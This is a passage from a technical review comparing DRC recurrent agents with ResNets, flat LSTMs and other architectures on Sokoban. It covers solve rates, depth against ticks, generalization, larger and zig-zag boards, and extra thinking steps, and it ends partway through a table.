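Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) also reimplemented DRC(3,3) in *Thinker*, to compare it on Sokoban with their own agent, which learns a model of its environment and how to use that model to try out moves. Their DRC, which they trained three times, solved 68% of levels after 20 million time steps, against 80% in the original work. By 50 million time steps the results were almost the same, at 92% and 93%.

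Taufeeque and colleagues describe this baseline as considerably slower to learn and lower at its peak. The evidence is stronger for slower learning than for a lower peak, because the gap had shrunk to one percentage point when training stopped. We can't tell whether the baseline would have caught up completely with more training.

After 20 million time steps, Thinker solved 88% of levels, 20 points more than Chung and colleagues' DRC but only eight more than the original DRC. The gap between the two DRC implementations was therefore larger than the gap between Thinker and the original, so an early lead of around ten points is hard to attribute to a network's design when the agents come from different groups. The slow start of DRC(9,1) is better evidence that design affects learning speed, because Guez and colleagues compared it with DRC(3,3) under the same training procedure.

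Bush and colleagues later trained one DRC(1,9) and one DRC(9,1), in addition to the DRC(3,3) they mainly studied. Together, the groups have published the following solve rates for agents trained and tested on unfiltered levels.

| Agent | Trained by | Time steps of training | Agents behind the figure | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Guez and colleagues | 20 million | 5 | 80% |
| DRC(3,3) | Chung and colleagues | 20 million | 3 | 68% |
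| DRC(3,3) | Guez and colleagues | 50 million | 5 | 93% |
| DRC(3,3) | Chung and colleagues | 50 million | 3 | 92% |
| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | 1 | 84.9% |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | 1 | 94.2% |
| DRC(3,3) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 100 million | 1, chosen from 5 | 95.4% |
| DRC(3,3) | Bush and colleagues | 250 million | 1 | 97.3% |
| DRC(3,3) | Guez and colleagues | 1 billion | 5 | 99% |
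| DRC(3,3) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 1 billion | 1, chosen from 5 | 99.2% |

Of Bush and colleagues' three agents, DRC(3,3) ranked first, DRC(9,1) second and DRC(1,9) last, but DRC(3,3) trained for two and a half times as long as the others. The extra training could account for much of its three-point lead over DRC(9,1), since DRC(3,3) improved by 2.5 points between 100 and 500 million time steps in Taufeeque and colleagues' training run.

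DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) trained for the same length of time and finished more than nine points apart. With only one agent of each kind, some of that difference could be luck, but the ordering matches what Guez and colleagues found over five runs. DRC(1,9) also solved fewer levels after 100 million time steps than either group's DRC(3,3) had solved after 50 million. Only large differences in training could reverse that result, so the weakness of repeating a single layer is the best-supported finding about the nine-application agents.

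The closest comparison for DRC(9,1) is Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(3,3), which was only 1.2 points ahead at 100 million time steps. This fits the original description of a slow start followed by similar performance, but it is weak evidence because the two agents had different inputs, penalties and code, and Taufeeque and colleagues chose theirs from five runs.

### Depth at equal computation

Anokhin and colleagues avoided some of these problems by varying the number of layers in their one-tick ConvLSTM agents from 1 to 16 while keeping computation roughly constant. To do this, they gave the shallower agents more or wider modules.

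They repeated the experiment at three levels of computation and trained three agents per design for 50 million time steps each. For each depth at each level of computation, they picked the design with the highest average reward in training. They then tested the agents with those designs on the 1,000 unfiltered test levels and got the following average solve rates.

| Layers | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
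|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 93.2% | 96.2% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| 16 | 79.0% | 88.7% | 88.6% |

At every budget, agents with four layers performed best, agents with two layers did almost as well, and agents with sixteen did much worse. The selection process slightly favoured shallow agents, because there were more ways to arrange a given amount of computation in one layer than in sixteen, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of eight to fourteen points between four layers and sixteen.

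Some of the agents allow an even closer comparison because they contain the same number of identical modules in different arrangements. Anokhin and colleagues report the average return (total reward per episode) for each agent.

| Modules | One layer of four | Two layers of two | Four layers of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, each 64 wide | 7.66 | 8.95 | 9.21 |
| Four, each 128 wide | 8.57 | 9.56 | 9.78 |
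| Four, each 512 wide | 9.50 | 10.09 | 10.19 |

The agents in each row use the same computation per move, have nearly the same number of weights and amount of memory, and differ mainly in how their modules are arranged. Going from one layer to two helped at every width, and going from two to four gave a small further gain. This is the clearest evidence that depth itself improves play, because in the DRC comparison every extra layer also added weights.

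Adding layers helps only up to a point. With sixteen modules, each 256 wide, the average return was 10.22 in two layers, 10.16 in four, and 7.74 in a single stack of sixteen layers. Adding layers could make an agent worse even when it also added computation. An agent with four layers, each containing one module 64 wide, solved 92.7% of the test levels. An agent with sixteen such layers solved 88.7%, using about four times as much computation per move.

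This decline resembles the slow start of DRC(9,1), which had overtaken DRC(3,3) on medium levels after a billion time steps. Anokhin and colleagues trained their agents for only 50 million, and the deep ones might also have caught up with more training. The learning rate fell during those 50 million steps, so a proper test would require training new agents on a longer schedule rather than extending the same runs.

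Anokhin and colleagues suggest that the training method may also contribute. Like Guez and colleagues, they backpropagate errors through only 20 time steps, which may make it harder to train deep layers whose state carries over between moves. Their agents without this recurrence continued to benefit from extra layers at greater depths, so great depth may be a problem for training only when combined with recurrence.

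Their results also suggest that small differences between DRC agents may not be reliable. Among the designs in the table of solve rates, the standard deviation across three runs was below 0.2 points for two and four layers at the large budget, but nearly four points for eight layers at the medium budget and sixteen at the large one. If runs of DRC(9,1) also had a standard deviation of nearly four points, an average of five would still be uncertain by about 1.7 points, a substantial part of its 2.5-point lead on medium levels. The runs probably differ less after a billion time steps, but Guez and colleagues do not give a figure for the spread.

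These agents all run their layers once per observation, so the experiment cannot show what extra ticks would add, but it does show that an agent can reach a high solve rate without them. At the large budget, the best agent had four layers and one tick, and it solved 98.7% of the test levels after 50 million time steps. The original DRC(3,3) had reached about 93% by then. The newer agent needed much more computation, with modules 512 wide instead of 32, so its higher solve rate does not mean that one tick is better than three.

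The best four-layer agent at the small budget has modules 64 wide, which makes it closer to a DRC in size. It solved 92.7% of the unfiltered levels, about the same as DRC(3,3) after equal training. A slightly deeper and wider stack can therefore match DRC(3,3) on these levels without repeating any layers. Anokhin and colleagues do not report solve rates on the medium or hard levels, where the extra computation from repeated ticks might matter more.

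## Comparison with ResNets, plain convolutional networks and flat LSTMs

Every DRC agent, whatever its D and N, keeps a memory from one move to the next, and that memory is a grid with one position for each square of the board. Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with ResNets and plain convolutional networks (CNNs), which have the grid but no memory between moves, and with flat LSTMs, which have memory but no grid. DRC(3,3) learned far faster than any of them. With long training, a ResNet came close to it on unfiltered levels but stayed well behind on medium ones.

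### What each network lacks

A ResNet, or residual network, is a deep convolutional network. Most of its layers compute a correction F(x) to their input x and add it on:

y = x + F(x)

This makes very deep networks easier to train. The Sokoban ResNet of Guez and colleagues has nine sections, each with an ordinary convolution followed by two residual blocks of one convolution each, for 27 convolutions in a row. The first two sections have 32 channels and shrink the 80x80 image to a 10x10 grid, and the other seven have 64. A hidden layer of 256 units then feeds the policy and value outputs. Guez and colleagues tried several ResNets on each game and kept the best, so this was a strong baseline.

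Taufeeque and colleagues built nearly the same ResNet for their 10x10 images, with nine blocks and 4x4 kernels throughout. It uses about 144 million multiplications per move, close to the 136 million for DRC(3,3) counted the same way. The ResNet can carry information about 40 squares within a move, compared with nine for DRC(3,3), because it has more convolutions and larger kernels.

Each convolution in a ResNet has its own weights, runs once per move, and stores nothing for the next move. The board still shows the agent everything it needs to choose the best move, but the agent has to work out its solution again after every move, while a DRC agent can continue where it left off. A ResNet also gives the same move probabilities for the same board, so waiting doesn't improve its choice.

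The CNN has nine convolutions, with the same channels as the nine sections of the ResNet but without the residual blocks.

The flat LSTM uses the same kind of encoder as the DRC, but a fully connected layer then compresses the 3,200 encoded numbers to 200. These go into ordinary LSTM layers with 200 hidden units each. Like a DRC(3,3), an LSTM(3,3) has memory and runs three recurrent layers for three ticks per move, but its memory has no separate position for each square. Its LSTM layers also don't share kernels across squares, so what they learn about pushing a box in one place doesn't automatically apply elsewhere.

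The flat LSTM also has a much smaller memory. Its three layers hold 1,200 numbers in their cell and hidden states, compared with 19,200 in a DRC(3,3). The two networks therefore differ in memory size as well as layout.

### The size of the ResNet

Guez and colleagues list the Sokoban ResNet as having 52,584,982 weights, about 26 times their figure for DRC(3,3), but Taufeeque and colleagues count 3,068,421 in their version. The larger figure is probably one of the typographical errors that Guez and colleagues acknowledged.

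The layer sizes in the 2019 description add up to about 3.17 million weights, which supports the lower figure. The published count of 52,584,982 was probably for the ResNet that Guez and colleagues describe for MiniPacman, which would have exactly that many weights if it received 80x80 Sokoban images. That ResNet does not shrink its input, so the layer after the convolutions would need 52.4 million weights by itself.

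The correction makes DRC(3,3)'s win over the ResNet look less impressive, because the ResNet has about 2.4 times as many weights, not dozens of times as many. More than half of the ResNet's weights are in the fully connected layer after the convolutions.

### Results on unfiltered levels

Guez and colleagues report the following solve rates on unfiltered test levels.

| Network | Grid | Memory between moves | After 20 million time steps | After 1 billion time steps |
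|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Yes | Yes | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Yes | No | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Yes | No | 25% | 92% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | No | Yes | 5% | 74% |

The biggest difference is in learning speed. DRC(3,3) led the ResNet by 66 percentage points after 20 million time steps and by three after a billion. In Chung and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet solved at most 45% of levels after 50 million time steps, compared with 93% for the original DRC(3,3).

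The CNN was ahead of the ResNet early on but fell behind later. DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) showed the same pattern on medium levels, where the deeper network started slowly and then overtook the other.

The plain CNN's 92% is high by earlier standards. In 2017, Weber and colleagues' standard model-free network solved fewer than 60% of similar levels after a billion steps. The CNN has no memory and no structure designed for planning, so some of the progress between 2017 and 2019 probably came from better training and tuning. The networks that did have such a structure solved fewer levels than the CNN. I2A, which simulates moves with a learned model, solved 84%; ATreeC, which builds a small search tree, solved 57%; and VIN, which imitates a planning algorithm called value iteration, solved 56%.

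The flat LSTM scored 18 points below the CNN, so memory and ticks were not enough to make up for the lack of a spatial grid. It also gained nothing from extra thinking steps. Its small memory and the compression to 200 numbers may partly explain these results, but Guez and colleagues did not test a larger flat LSTM on Sokoban.

Experiments on five Atari games suggest that the grid matters less outside puzzles like Sokoban. DRC(3,3) did significantly better than the flat LSTMs on two games and about as well on the other three. These LSTMs received the encoded image without compression, which made them much larger than the Sokoban versions. Both kinds of network generally did better with three layers and three ticks than with one layer and one tick.

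In other grid games, DRC(3,3) again learned faster than CNNs and ResNets, though some of the final differences were small. On 32x32 Gridworld levels, it solved 30% after a million time steps and 99% after ten million, compared with 3% and 90% for a CNN. VIN, which like the CNN has no memory between moves, learned faster than DRC(3,3) at first, solving 80% after a million time steps, but finished slightly lower, at 97%. In Boxworld, DRC(3,3) solved about 80% of levels after 200 million time steps, compared with about 50% for the best ResNet, but several methods eventually solved nearly every level.

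### The gap on medium levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and the ResNet for twice as long and also tested them on medium levels. They trained both networks only on unfiltered levels. The figures are for one network of each kind, chosen from five.

| Time steps of training | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
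| 500 million | 97.9% | 93.1% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 95.4% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 97.9% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

The gap shrinks from 7.6 points to 1.4 on unfiltered levels and from 29.3 points to 17.2 on medium levels, where it remains large.

The gap on unfiltered levels narrows partly because DRC(3,3) has almost no room left to improve. After two billion time steps, the ResNet failed on 21 of the 1,000 unfiltered levels and DRC(3,3) failed on seven, so the ResNet failed three times as often. On medium levels, it failed 1.7 times as often. The difference is easier to see on medium levels, but these results don't show that DRC(3,3) has a larger relative advantage on harder puzzles.

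DRC(3,3) solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels after 100 million time steps, and the ResNet solved the same share after a billion. At those points, they solved 47.9% and 50.0% of medium levels, respectively. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that, across their saved networks, DRC and ResNet agents with similar results on easier levels tended to have similar results on harder ones. However, when both networks solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels, DRC(3,3) was seven percentage points ahead on medium ones. Still, most of its advantage seems to be that it reaches a given standard of play in far fewer time steps.

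The ResNet may also do some planning, since a probe can predict its later box pushes from its activations. Memory does not guarantee better play than depth. In the same experiments, DRC(1,1) solved fewer medium levels than the ResNet, although it can carry its computation from move to move. But DRC(1,1) does only about an eighth as much computation per move as the ResNet, and its learning curve did not match the original one, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of memory alone.

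### An agent with almost no depth and no memory

Guez and colleagues used a more extreme case, a memory-reset DRC(1,1), to select medium levels. It solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels.

Resetting the memory removes most of what makes the network a DRC. With one layer and one tick, the previous cell state, the previous output, the top-down input and the pooled summary are all zero. The ConvLSTM equations then reduce to

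c = i ⊙ u

h = o ⊙ tanh(i ⊙ u)

where i, o and u depend only on the encoded observation and the boundary channel. The forget gate has nothing to keep. What remains is an encoder with two convolutions, one gated convolution, and the head. This agent cannot remember a plan from one move to the next. It also has very little room to work one out step by step within a move.

A high solve rate on unfiltered levels is therefore weak evidence that an agent plans over several moves. DRC(3,3) solves about 99% of these levels, only about four percentage points more than a small agent that could hardly plan that far ahead. The small agent probably relies on learned rules, such as not pushing boxes into corners, and a rough sense of which box to move next. This fits Bush and colleagues' warning that good play in Sokoban may come from heuristics.

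DRC(3,3) may still solve the easy levels by a different method, because the solve rate doesn't show how an agent solved a level.

Medium levels are a better test because the memory-reset agent failed all of them in ten attempts. But they don't strictly require memory either, since the ResNet of Taufeeque and colleagues has none and solved 59.4% of them. If those levels need planning, a deep enough network can apparently plan within a single move.

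### Taking memory away from the same network

A ResNet and a DRC differ in their kernels, gates and number of weights as well as in memory. Anokhin and colleagues isolated the effect of memory better by comparing their one-tick ConvLSTM agents with otherwise similar agents that started each move with an empty state. The table gives the solve rates of both kinds of agent on unfiltered test levels at the large budget, again after 50 million time steps.

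| Layers | State carried between moves | State reset at every move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

Memory improved performance by more than 90 points with one layer but by less than four with eight, and with sixteen layers the agents without memory did better. Layers and memory can therefore partly replace each other. An agent with memory can spread a long computation over several moves, while one without memory needs more layers because it has to finish the computation before each move.

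The best agent with memory still beat the best one without it, 98.7% to 93.0%. The gap was wider at the smallest budget, 92.7% to 74.6%. Two things may exaggerate these gaps. Anokhin and colleagues point out that the ConvLSTM has components for storing state, which are of little use when the state is always empty. Training was also short, and the earlier ResNets caught up slowly over hundreds of millions of time steps.

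The newer agent's 93.0% solve rate also shows that agents without memory do not necessarily learn slowly. The original DRC(3,3) had the same solve rate after the same number of time steps, though the newer agent has sixteen layers with thirteen modules in each.

The 4.6% for one layer seems to contradict the 95% of the memory-reset DRC(1,1). One possible reason is the head, which contains most of the weights in a DRC(1,1) and has separate weights for every square. The agents of Anokhin and colleagues instead average over the squares, in one case with learned weightings, so their heads have much less information about where things are. If this is the explanation, the head is responsible for much of the memory-reset DRC(1,1)'s performance. Training time may matter too, since Anokhin and colleagues trained for only 50 million time steps, which is short, and Guez and colleagues do not state how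 long they trained their agent. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

### Repeating layers without memory

Rusch and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using computation within a single move, in agents with no memory between moves. One agent was their looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers up to 16 times and has about 0.5 million weights. Another was a stack of 16 such blocks, each with its own weights, for a total of about 8 million. The stack is closer to a ResNet because it doesn't repeat any blocks.

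After 100 million time steps on unfiltered Boxoban levels, the looped agent had roughly twice the solve rate of the stack. A network that ran the block only once learned almost nothing. Versions with four or eight repetitions did much worse than one with sixteen, so the agent needed the extra computation as well as the shared weights. The looped agent also clearly outperformed a DRC(3,3) that Rusch and colleagues adapted to work without memory between moves, but they did not test it against an ordinary DRC(3,3).

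This looks like the opposite of the DRC result, in which repeating one layer nine times worked less well than stacking nine different layers. But the repeated units are quite different. A transformer block can connect any two squares in one pass, while a ConvLSTM layer connects only neighbouring squares, apart from the pooled summary. The block also contains two transformer layers, so each repetition does more varied work. The stack may also need more than 100 million time steps to reach its best performance, as both the ResNet and DRC(9,1) started slowly and improved later.

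Repetition also helped agents outside Sokoban. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Raj Ghugare and colleagues trained agents that run a recurrent block several times before acting, and found that more repetitions improved performance significantly across more than 30 tasks. When they trained agents to reach only nearby goals and then tested them on distant ones, the repeating agents outperformed residual networks with five times as many weights.

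## Learning from few levels and solving larger puzzles

The agents compared so far mostly trained on hundreds of thousands of levels, then played new ones of the same size with the same number of boxes. An agent could pass such a test using rules of thumb that work only on that kind of level. Guez and colleagues made the test harder by reducing the number of training levels and, in a separate experiment, by adding boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues later tried larger boards. DRC(3,3) did well with fewer training levels and with extra boxes, but solved only a small share of the larger puzzles.

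### Training on fewer levels

Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on all 900,000 unfiltered levels, on 10,000 of them, and on 1,000, then tested the agents on unseen unfiltered and medium levels. A billion time steps contain at least 8.3 million episodes, so an agent plays each level on average about nine times with 900,000 levels, 830 times with 10,000, and 8,300 times with 1,000.

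So much repetition gives a network the chance to memorise moves that work only on particular levels. The generalization gap shows how far its success depends on having seen a level before:

gap = solve rate on training levels − solve rate on unseen levels

With 10,000 training levels, the gap between the percentages of training and unseen levels solved was 6.5 points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 points for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) also solved more unseen levels and had the smaller gap with the other two training sets. The results on unfiltered levels are the fairer comparison because the medium set was filtered using a version of DRC(1,1).

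The result surprised Guez and colleagues because researchers usually expect a larger network to overfit more. It has more weights to store the quirks of its training examples, and the risk should be greatest when there are few examples. They pointed to recent findings that generalization depends more on a network's design and the nature of the data than on the network's size. Those findings came from supervised learning, where networks learn from examples with known answers.

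However, memorising levels depends on the number of weights, and DRC(3,3) has only about 30% more than DRC(1,1). It has three times the recurrent memory and uses at least three times the computation per move, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of extra computation than about the effect of extra weights.

A plausible explanation is that a network memorises when it has no better way to earn rewards. If DRC(1,1) cannot work out a long solution before it has to push a box, storing the right moves for each training level will still raise its score. DRC(3,3) can compute more of the solution from the board, which also works on new levels. The head has separate weights for every square, so it would be a natural place to store level-specific moves, but nobody has checked whether they are there.

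DRC(3,3) may also have done better because it solved more levels during training and so saw more good solutions to learn from. To remove this advantage, Guez and colleagues had an expert policy play the training levels, then trained both networks to predict its moves. On small datasets the two had similar training errors, but DRC(3,3) was better at predicting the expert's moves on unseen levels. Its advantage thus comes at least partly from how it generalizes from examples. The control measures agreement with the expert's moves, though, and a network that agrees on most moves can still make a level unsolvable with one wrong push.

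### Why 1,000 levels were hard to learn

The Sokoban agents trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than agents trained on larger sets did. In supervised learning, by contrast, a smaller training set is normally easier to fit because there are fewer answers to memorise.

Guez and colleagues attribute this to exploration. A reinforcement learning agent is not given solutions, so it must find the solution to a level before it can memorise it. A large set contains levels of many difficulties, so the agent can solve some easy ones almost by accident and use what it learns to solve slightly harder ones. With only 1,000 levels, there may be too few of intermediate difficulty for this to continue, and the agent can settle into a way of playing that small changes do not improve. Guez and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by adding easy levels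 to the small set.

The low training solve rate also affects what the gap means. An agent that fails every level has a gap of zero, so a small gap is a good sign only if the agent also solves many levels.

The same comparison in Boxworld, a game of locked boxes, gave very similar results with training sets of about 22,000, 5,000 and 800 levels. The smaller gap for DRC(3,3) is therefore not specific to Sokoban, although both games take place on a grid, which suits convolutions.

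### Few levels or few time steps

Researchers use "data efficiency" to mean both learning from few distinct levels and learning in few time steps. DRC(3,3) does both well, but they are different abilities. When it first solved 80% of the unfiltered test levels, after 20 million time steps, it had played only a few hundred thousand episodes, so it had probably not seen most of the 900,000 training levels. Its experience was limited but almost all varied, whereas an agent in the 10,000-level experiment can train for a long time with very little variety.

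An agent could learn quickly in time steps but generalize poorly from few levels, or the reverse. A slow learner might still extract general rules from a small set of levels if it trains on them enough times. DRC(9,1) and the ResNet both learned slowly, but no published result shows how either would generalize from 10,000 levels.

Learning from few levels is more relevant than solving larger puzzles to the argument that DRC agents plan. Every level has the same rules, so even 1,000 levels are enough for a planner to learn how boxes move. The small gap of DRC(3,3) fits this argument. DRC(1,1) has the same encoder and the same kind of convolutional layers, but its gap was five times as large, so a design that suits grid puzzles cannot fully explain DRC(3,3)'s small gap.

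### More boxes

Guez and colleagues also tested agents trained on four-box levels with up to seven boxes, without changing the board size. DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5 percentage points from four boxes to seven, while DRC(1,1)'s fell by 18.5.

For comparison, I2A, the model-based agent of Weber and colleagues, had a reported loss of 34 points. The 2017 results also cover a standard model-free network.

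| Agent | Solve rate with four boxes | Solve rate with seven boxes | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Not stated | Over 90% | 3.5 |
| DRC(1,1) | Not stated | Under 80% | 18.5 |
| I2A | 87% | 53% | 34 |
| Standard network (2017) | 60% | 23% | 37 |

I2A had an advantage in training because it had almost no opportunity to memorise levels. Weber and colleagues generated a new level for every episode, and fewer than 0.7% of 40 million levels were repeats. It still lost far more points than either DRC agent, even though it could simulate the effect of its moves on a board with any number of boxes.

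Comparing drops in percentage points can mislead when agents start from different solve rates. If DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the four-box levels, as it did on the unfiltered test set, its failure rate rose more than fourfold, from 1% with four boxes to 4.5% with seven. I2A's rose slightly less than fourfold, from 13% to 47%. By that measure, extra boxes hurt the two agents about equally, and DRC(3,3) did better mainly because it started with a much lower failure rate. Its advantage over DRC(1,1) is clearer, since DRC(1,1) failed on more than a fifth of the seven-box levels, at least four times the 4.5% estimated for DRC(3,3).

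Levels with more boxes are also not necessarily much harder. In *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks*, Pastukhov (2025) trained a very different agent, HalfWeg, on four boxes and tested it on one to nine. HalfWeg proposes a board position partway to the goal, then splits each half of the task the same way until only short sequences of moves remain. Its solve rate stayed between about 77% and 82% on levels with four to nine boxes. Either HalfWeg generalizes very well or its level generator does not make levels with more boxes much harder. The fall in I2A's solve rate suggests that extra boxes did make the 2017 levels harder. Comparison with an agent trained on seven boxes would show how much of each drop in solve rate comes from harder levels rather than unfamiliar ones, but neither Guez and colleagues nor Weber and colleagues report such an agent.

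The design of a DRC network helps explain why it can handle additional boxes. Its convolutions process every box in the same way, and Bush and colleagues found that their DRC(3,3) extends several parts of its plan at once, so it does not need a separate mechanism for a fifth or sixth box. However, more boxes create more conflicts over squares and targets, which take more computation to resolve. That could be why DRC(1,1), which also processes every box in the same way, lost so many more points.

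The extra-box test and the restricted training sets cannot separate the effect of layers from the effect of ticks, because DRC(3,3) has two more of each than DRC(1,1) and no agent in between was tested. DRC(1,9) would be the most informative addition, because it differs from DRC(1,1) only in ticks. If its gap after training on 10,000 levels were much smaller than 33.5 points, the extra ticks alone would explain the difference. Anokhin and colleagues varied depth separately from ticks, but they did not restrict the training levels or add boxes.

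### Larger boards

Only the head restricts a trained DRC(3,3) to 10x10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the head and kept the rest of the network in their 2024 study.

They had found that the third layer's output at the last tick encodes the agent's next move on squares all over the board. For each of the four moves, they trained a probe that gives every square a reading for that move. The new head combines the readings into a score for each move a:

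score(a) = 1.21 × mean(a) − 0.06 × max(a) + 0.21 × share(a) + b(a)

Here mean(a) and max(a) are the average and the highest reading on the board, share(a) is the proportion of squares with a positive reading, and b(a) is a constant for each move. These seven numbers, fitted on 3,000 Boxoban levels, work on a board of any size. They replace a head that has more than 800,000 weights.

The new head chose the same move as the original about 78% of the time on validation levels. Some differences are harmless, because several moves are often equally good, but others could make the level unsolvable. The results on larger boards therefore probably understate what the ConvLSTM layers can do.

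The test levels came from a set of collections that Borgar Þorsteinsson published in 2009.

| Size of level | Levels | Solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side over ten squares | 486 | 221 | 45% |
| One side over ten | 203 | 38 | 19% |
| Both sides over ten | 484 | 64 | 13% |

An earlier version of the paper gives a similar count for the largest levels, 59 of 480.

The 13% is low, but so is the 45% on levels no larger than those in training. With its original head, the same agent solves 99% of unfiltered Boxoban levels, so much of the difficulty must come from something other than size, such as the style of the levels, the number of boxes or the new head.

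The results by collection are consistent with this. Without thinking steps, the agent solved 14 of the 19 levels in *Sokoban Jr. 1* that have both sides over ten squares. The largest level it solved there was 18x21, almost four times the area of a training level. It solved none of the 40 levels in *Nabokosmos*, although no level in that collection has both sides over ten. It did best on *Dimitri & Yorick*, a set made for children, where it solved 87%. Taufeeque and colleagues note that they had also struggled with the collections in which the agent solved nothing.

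Memorised boards cannot easily explain the successes, because no training board had those dimensions. The successes show that much of what the network learned applies to any part of any board, but not that it searches, since good local rules would also transfer to a larger board. We also cannot infer the effects of depth or ticks from them, because Taufeeque and colleagues ran this test only on DRC(3,3).

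### Zig-zag levels

Taufeeque and colleagues built levels that follow one pattern at any scale to separate size from other kinds of difficulty. The agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through vertical lanes that zig-zag across the board. Larger levels have more and longer lanes, but the method for solving them is the same.

DRC(3,3) solved these levels up to 15x15, which has five lanes, and failed at 16x16 and above. On the larger boards, it pushed boxes through some lanes but did not find the rest of the route. Extra thinking steps did not help, however many it was given.

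That last result is evidence against a simple shortage of computation. The state carries over between moves, so enough thinking steps should let a plan extend across any of these boards. More ticks per move would probably not help either, because they would apply the same kernels to the same state.

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found a more specific cause. As the network extends a planned route from square to square, the activations that represent the route weaken. On a 40x40 board, the original network could not extend its plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares. It had trained only on small boards, which did not require its kernels to extend a plan much further.

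Multiplying by 1.2 the kernels that feed hidden states into the cell state, without retraining, let the agent solve zig-zag levels up to 25x25. It also solved a 40x40 version of a level in which the network's first planned route runs into a wall and has to be replaced. The original network solved that level at 20x20 but not at 30x30.

A simplified calculation shows why such a small change could matter. Suppose a plan keeps 90% of its strength with each square it advances. After 15 squares, about 21% (0.9^15) is left. Multiplying 0.9 by 1.2 gives 1.08, so the plan no longer fades, and the tanh function stops it from growing without limit. Multiplying 0.9 by 1.4 gives 1.26, which would strengthen wrong routes as well as right ones. In the real network, a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop on the 40x40 board, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The paper's main text gives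 1.4 as the successful factor, but the detailed account in its appendix gives 1.2.

This repair is good evidence that the network learned a general way to extend routes. Strengthening some existing weights could not have taught it to get through a sixth lane, so it must already have had a method that applied there. But the method works reliably only over distances similar to those in training, and even the modified network failed on zig-zag levels larger than 25x25. A conventional search program would also need more time and memory on a larger board, but its partial plans would not fade as they grew longer.

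The network also has limitations besides distance. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which DRC(3,3) keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target. In 2025, they also reported that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network switch to a different plan for no apparent reason. They could not explain what determines when it switches from one box to another. The network may therefore have a fairly general method for finding a route for a box, but less dependable rules for choosing which box goes to which target and in what order.

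## Extra thinking steps in agents with different depths and tick counts

Thinking steps help DRC(3,3) on levels of ordinary size, although they did not enable it to solve the largest zig-zag levels. Six thinking steps raised a fully trained DRC(3,3)'s solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. For two agents with much less training, five thinking steps added 5.3 points for DRC(9,1) but only 0.8 for DRC(1,9), although both did the same amount of extra computation.

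### How thinking steps differ from ticks

The number of ticks, N, is part of a network's design. The agent runs N ticks before every move, both during and after training, so its weights adapt to that number. Thinking steps are added after training and do not change the weights. In each thinking step, the agent repeats its usual N ticks on the opening board without moving.

Since the encoded board e is the same each time and the state carries over, k thinking steps simply prolong the computation before the first move. The repeat recurrence becomes

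s^n = F(s^{n−1}, e) for n = 1, …, (k + 1)N

instead of stopping at n = N. With five thinking steps, DRC(3,3) runs 18 ticks before its first move instead of three. Every later move gets three ticks as usual.

A DRC(1,1) with eight thinking steps therefore runs its layer nine times before its first move, the same number as a DRC(1,9) with no thinking steps. The two agents still differ because the DRC(1,9) was trained with nine ticks per move and also runs nine ticks before every later move in the level.

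### Gains in fully trained agents

Guez and colleagues tested five trained DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels and found a gain of about five points from extra thinking steps. The flat LSTM that gained nothing had one layer and one tick. It also carries memory from step to step, so memory alone does not make extra thinking steps useful. Guez and colleagues do not report the same test for the flat LSTM(3,3).

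Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) ran a larger test in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the first version of the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues. On 50,000 medium levels, their DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% without thinking steps and 81.3% with six, the best result in a test of up to 16 steps. DRC(1,1) gained a similar amount from a lower starting point. Both gains compare the best number of thinking steps with none, which makes them look a little larger than if the number had been fixed in advance.

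With six thinking steps, DRC(3,3) solved about 29% of the levels it had failed without them (6.9% of all levels), but failed about 3% of those it had solved (2.2% of all levels). Among the levels it solved both with and without the extra steps, it finished faster on about a quarter and more slowly on 7%. Extra thinking time therefore helps on average, but not reliably. A search program that kept the best solution found so far would not lose levels in this way.

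Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also tried 2 to 128 thinking steps on the human-made puzzle collections, using the DRC(3,3) with the replacement head. In most collections, two to four steps helped a little and more did not. On *Dimitri & Yorick*, the children's set, two steps raised the solve rate from 87% to 93%, a difference of four levels out of 61. Some of the improvement is probably luck, because these are the best results from several settings. The effect varied widely between levels. The agent needed 128 thinking steps to solve one level of the *XSokoban* collection. It solved another level with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

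### Equal computation, unequal gains

A thinking step takes more computation in agents with more layers or more ticks. Each step contains N ticks, and each tick runs D layers, so k thinking steps add k × N ticks and k × D × N module applications. The table gives the figures for five thinking steps.

| Agent | Ticks added | Module applications added | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
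| DRC(1,1) | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| DRC(3,3) | 15 | 45 | 18 |
| DRC(9,1) | 5 | 45 | 6 |
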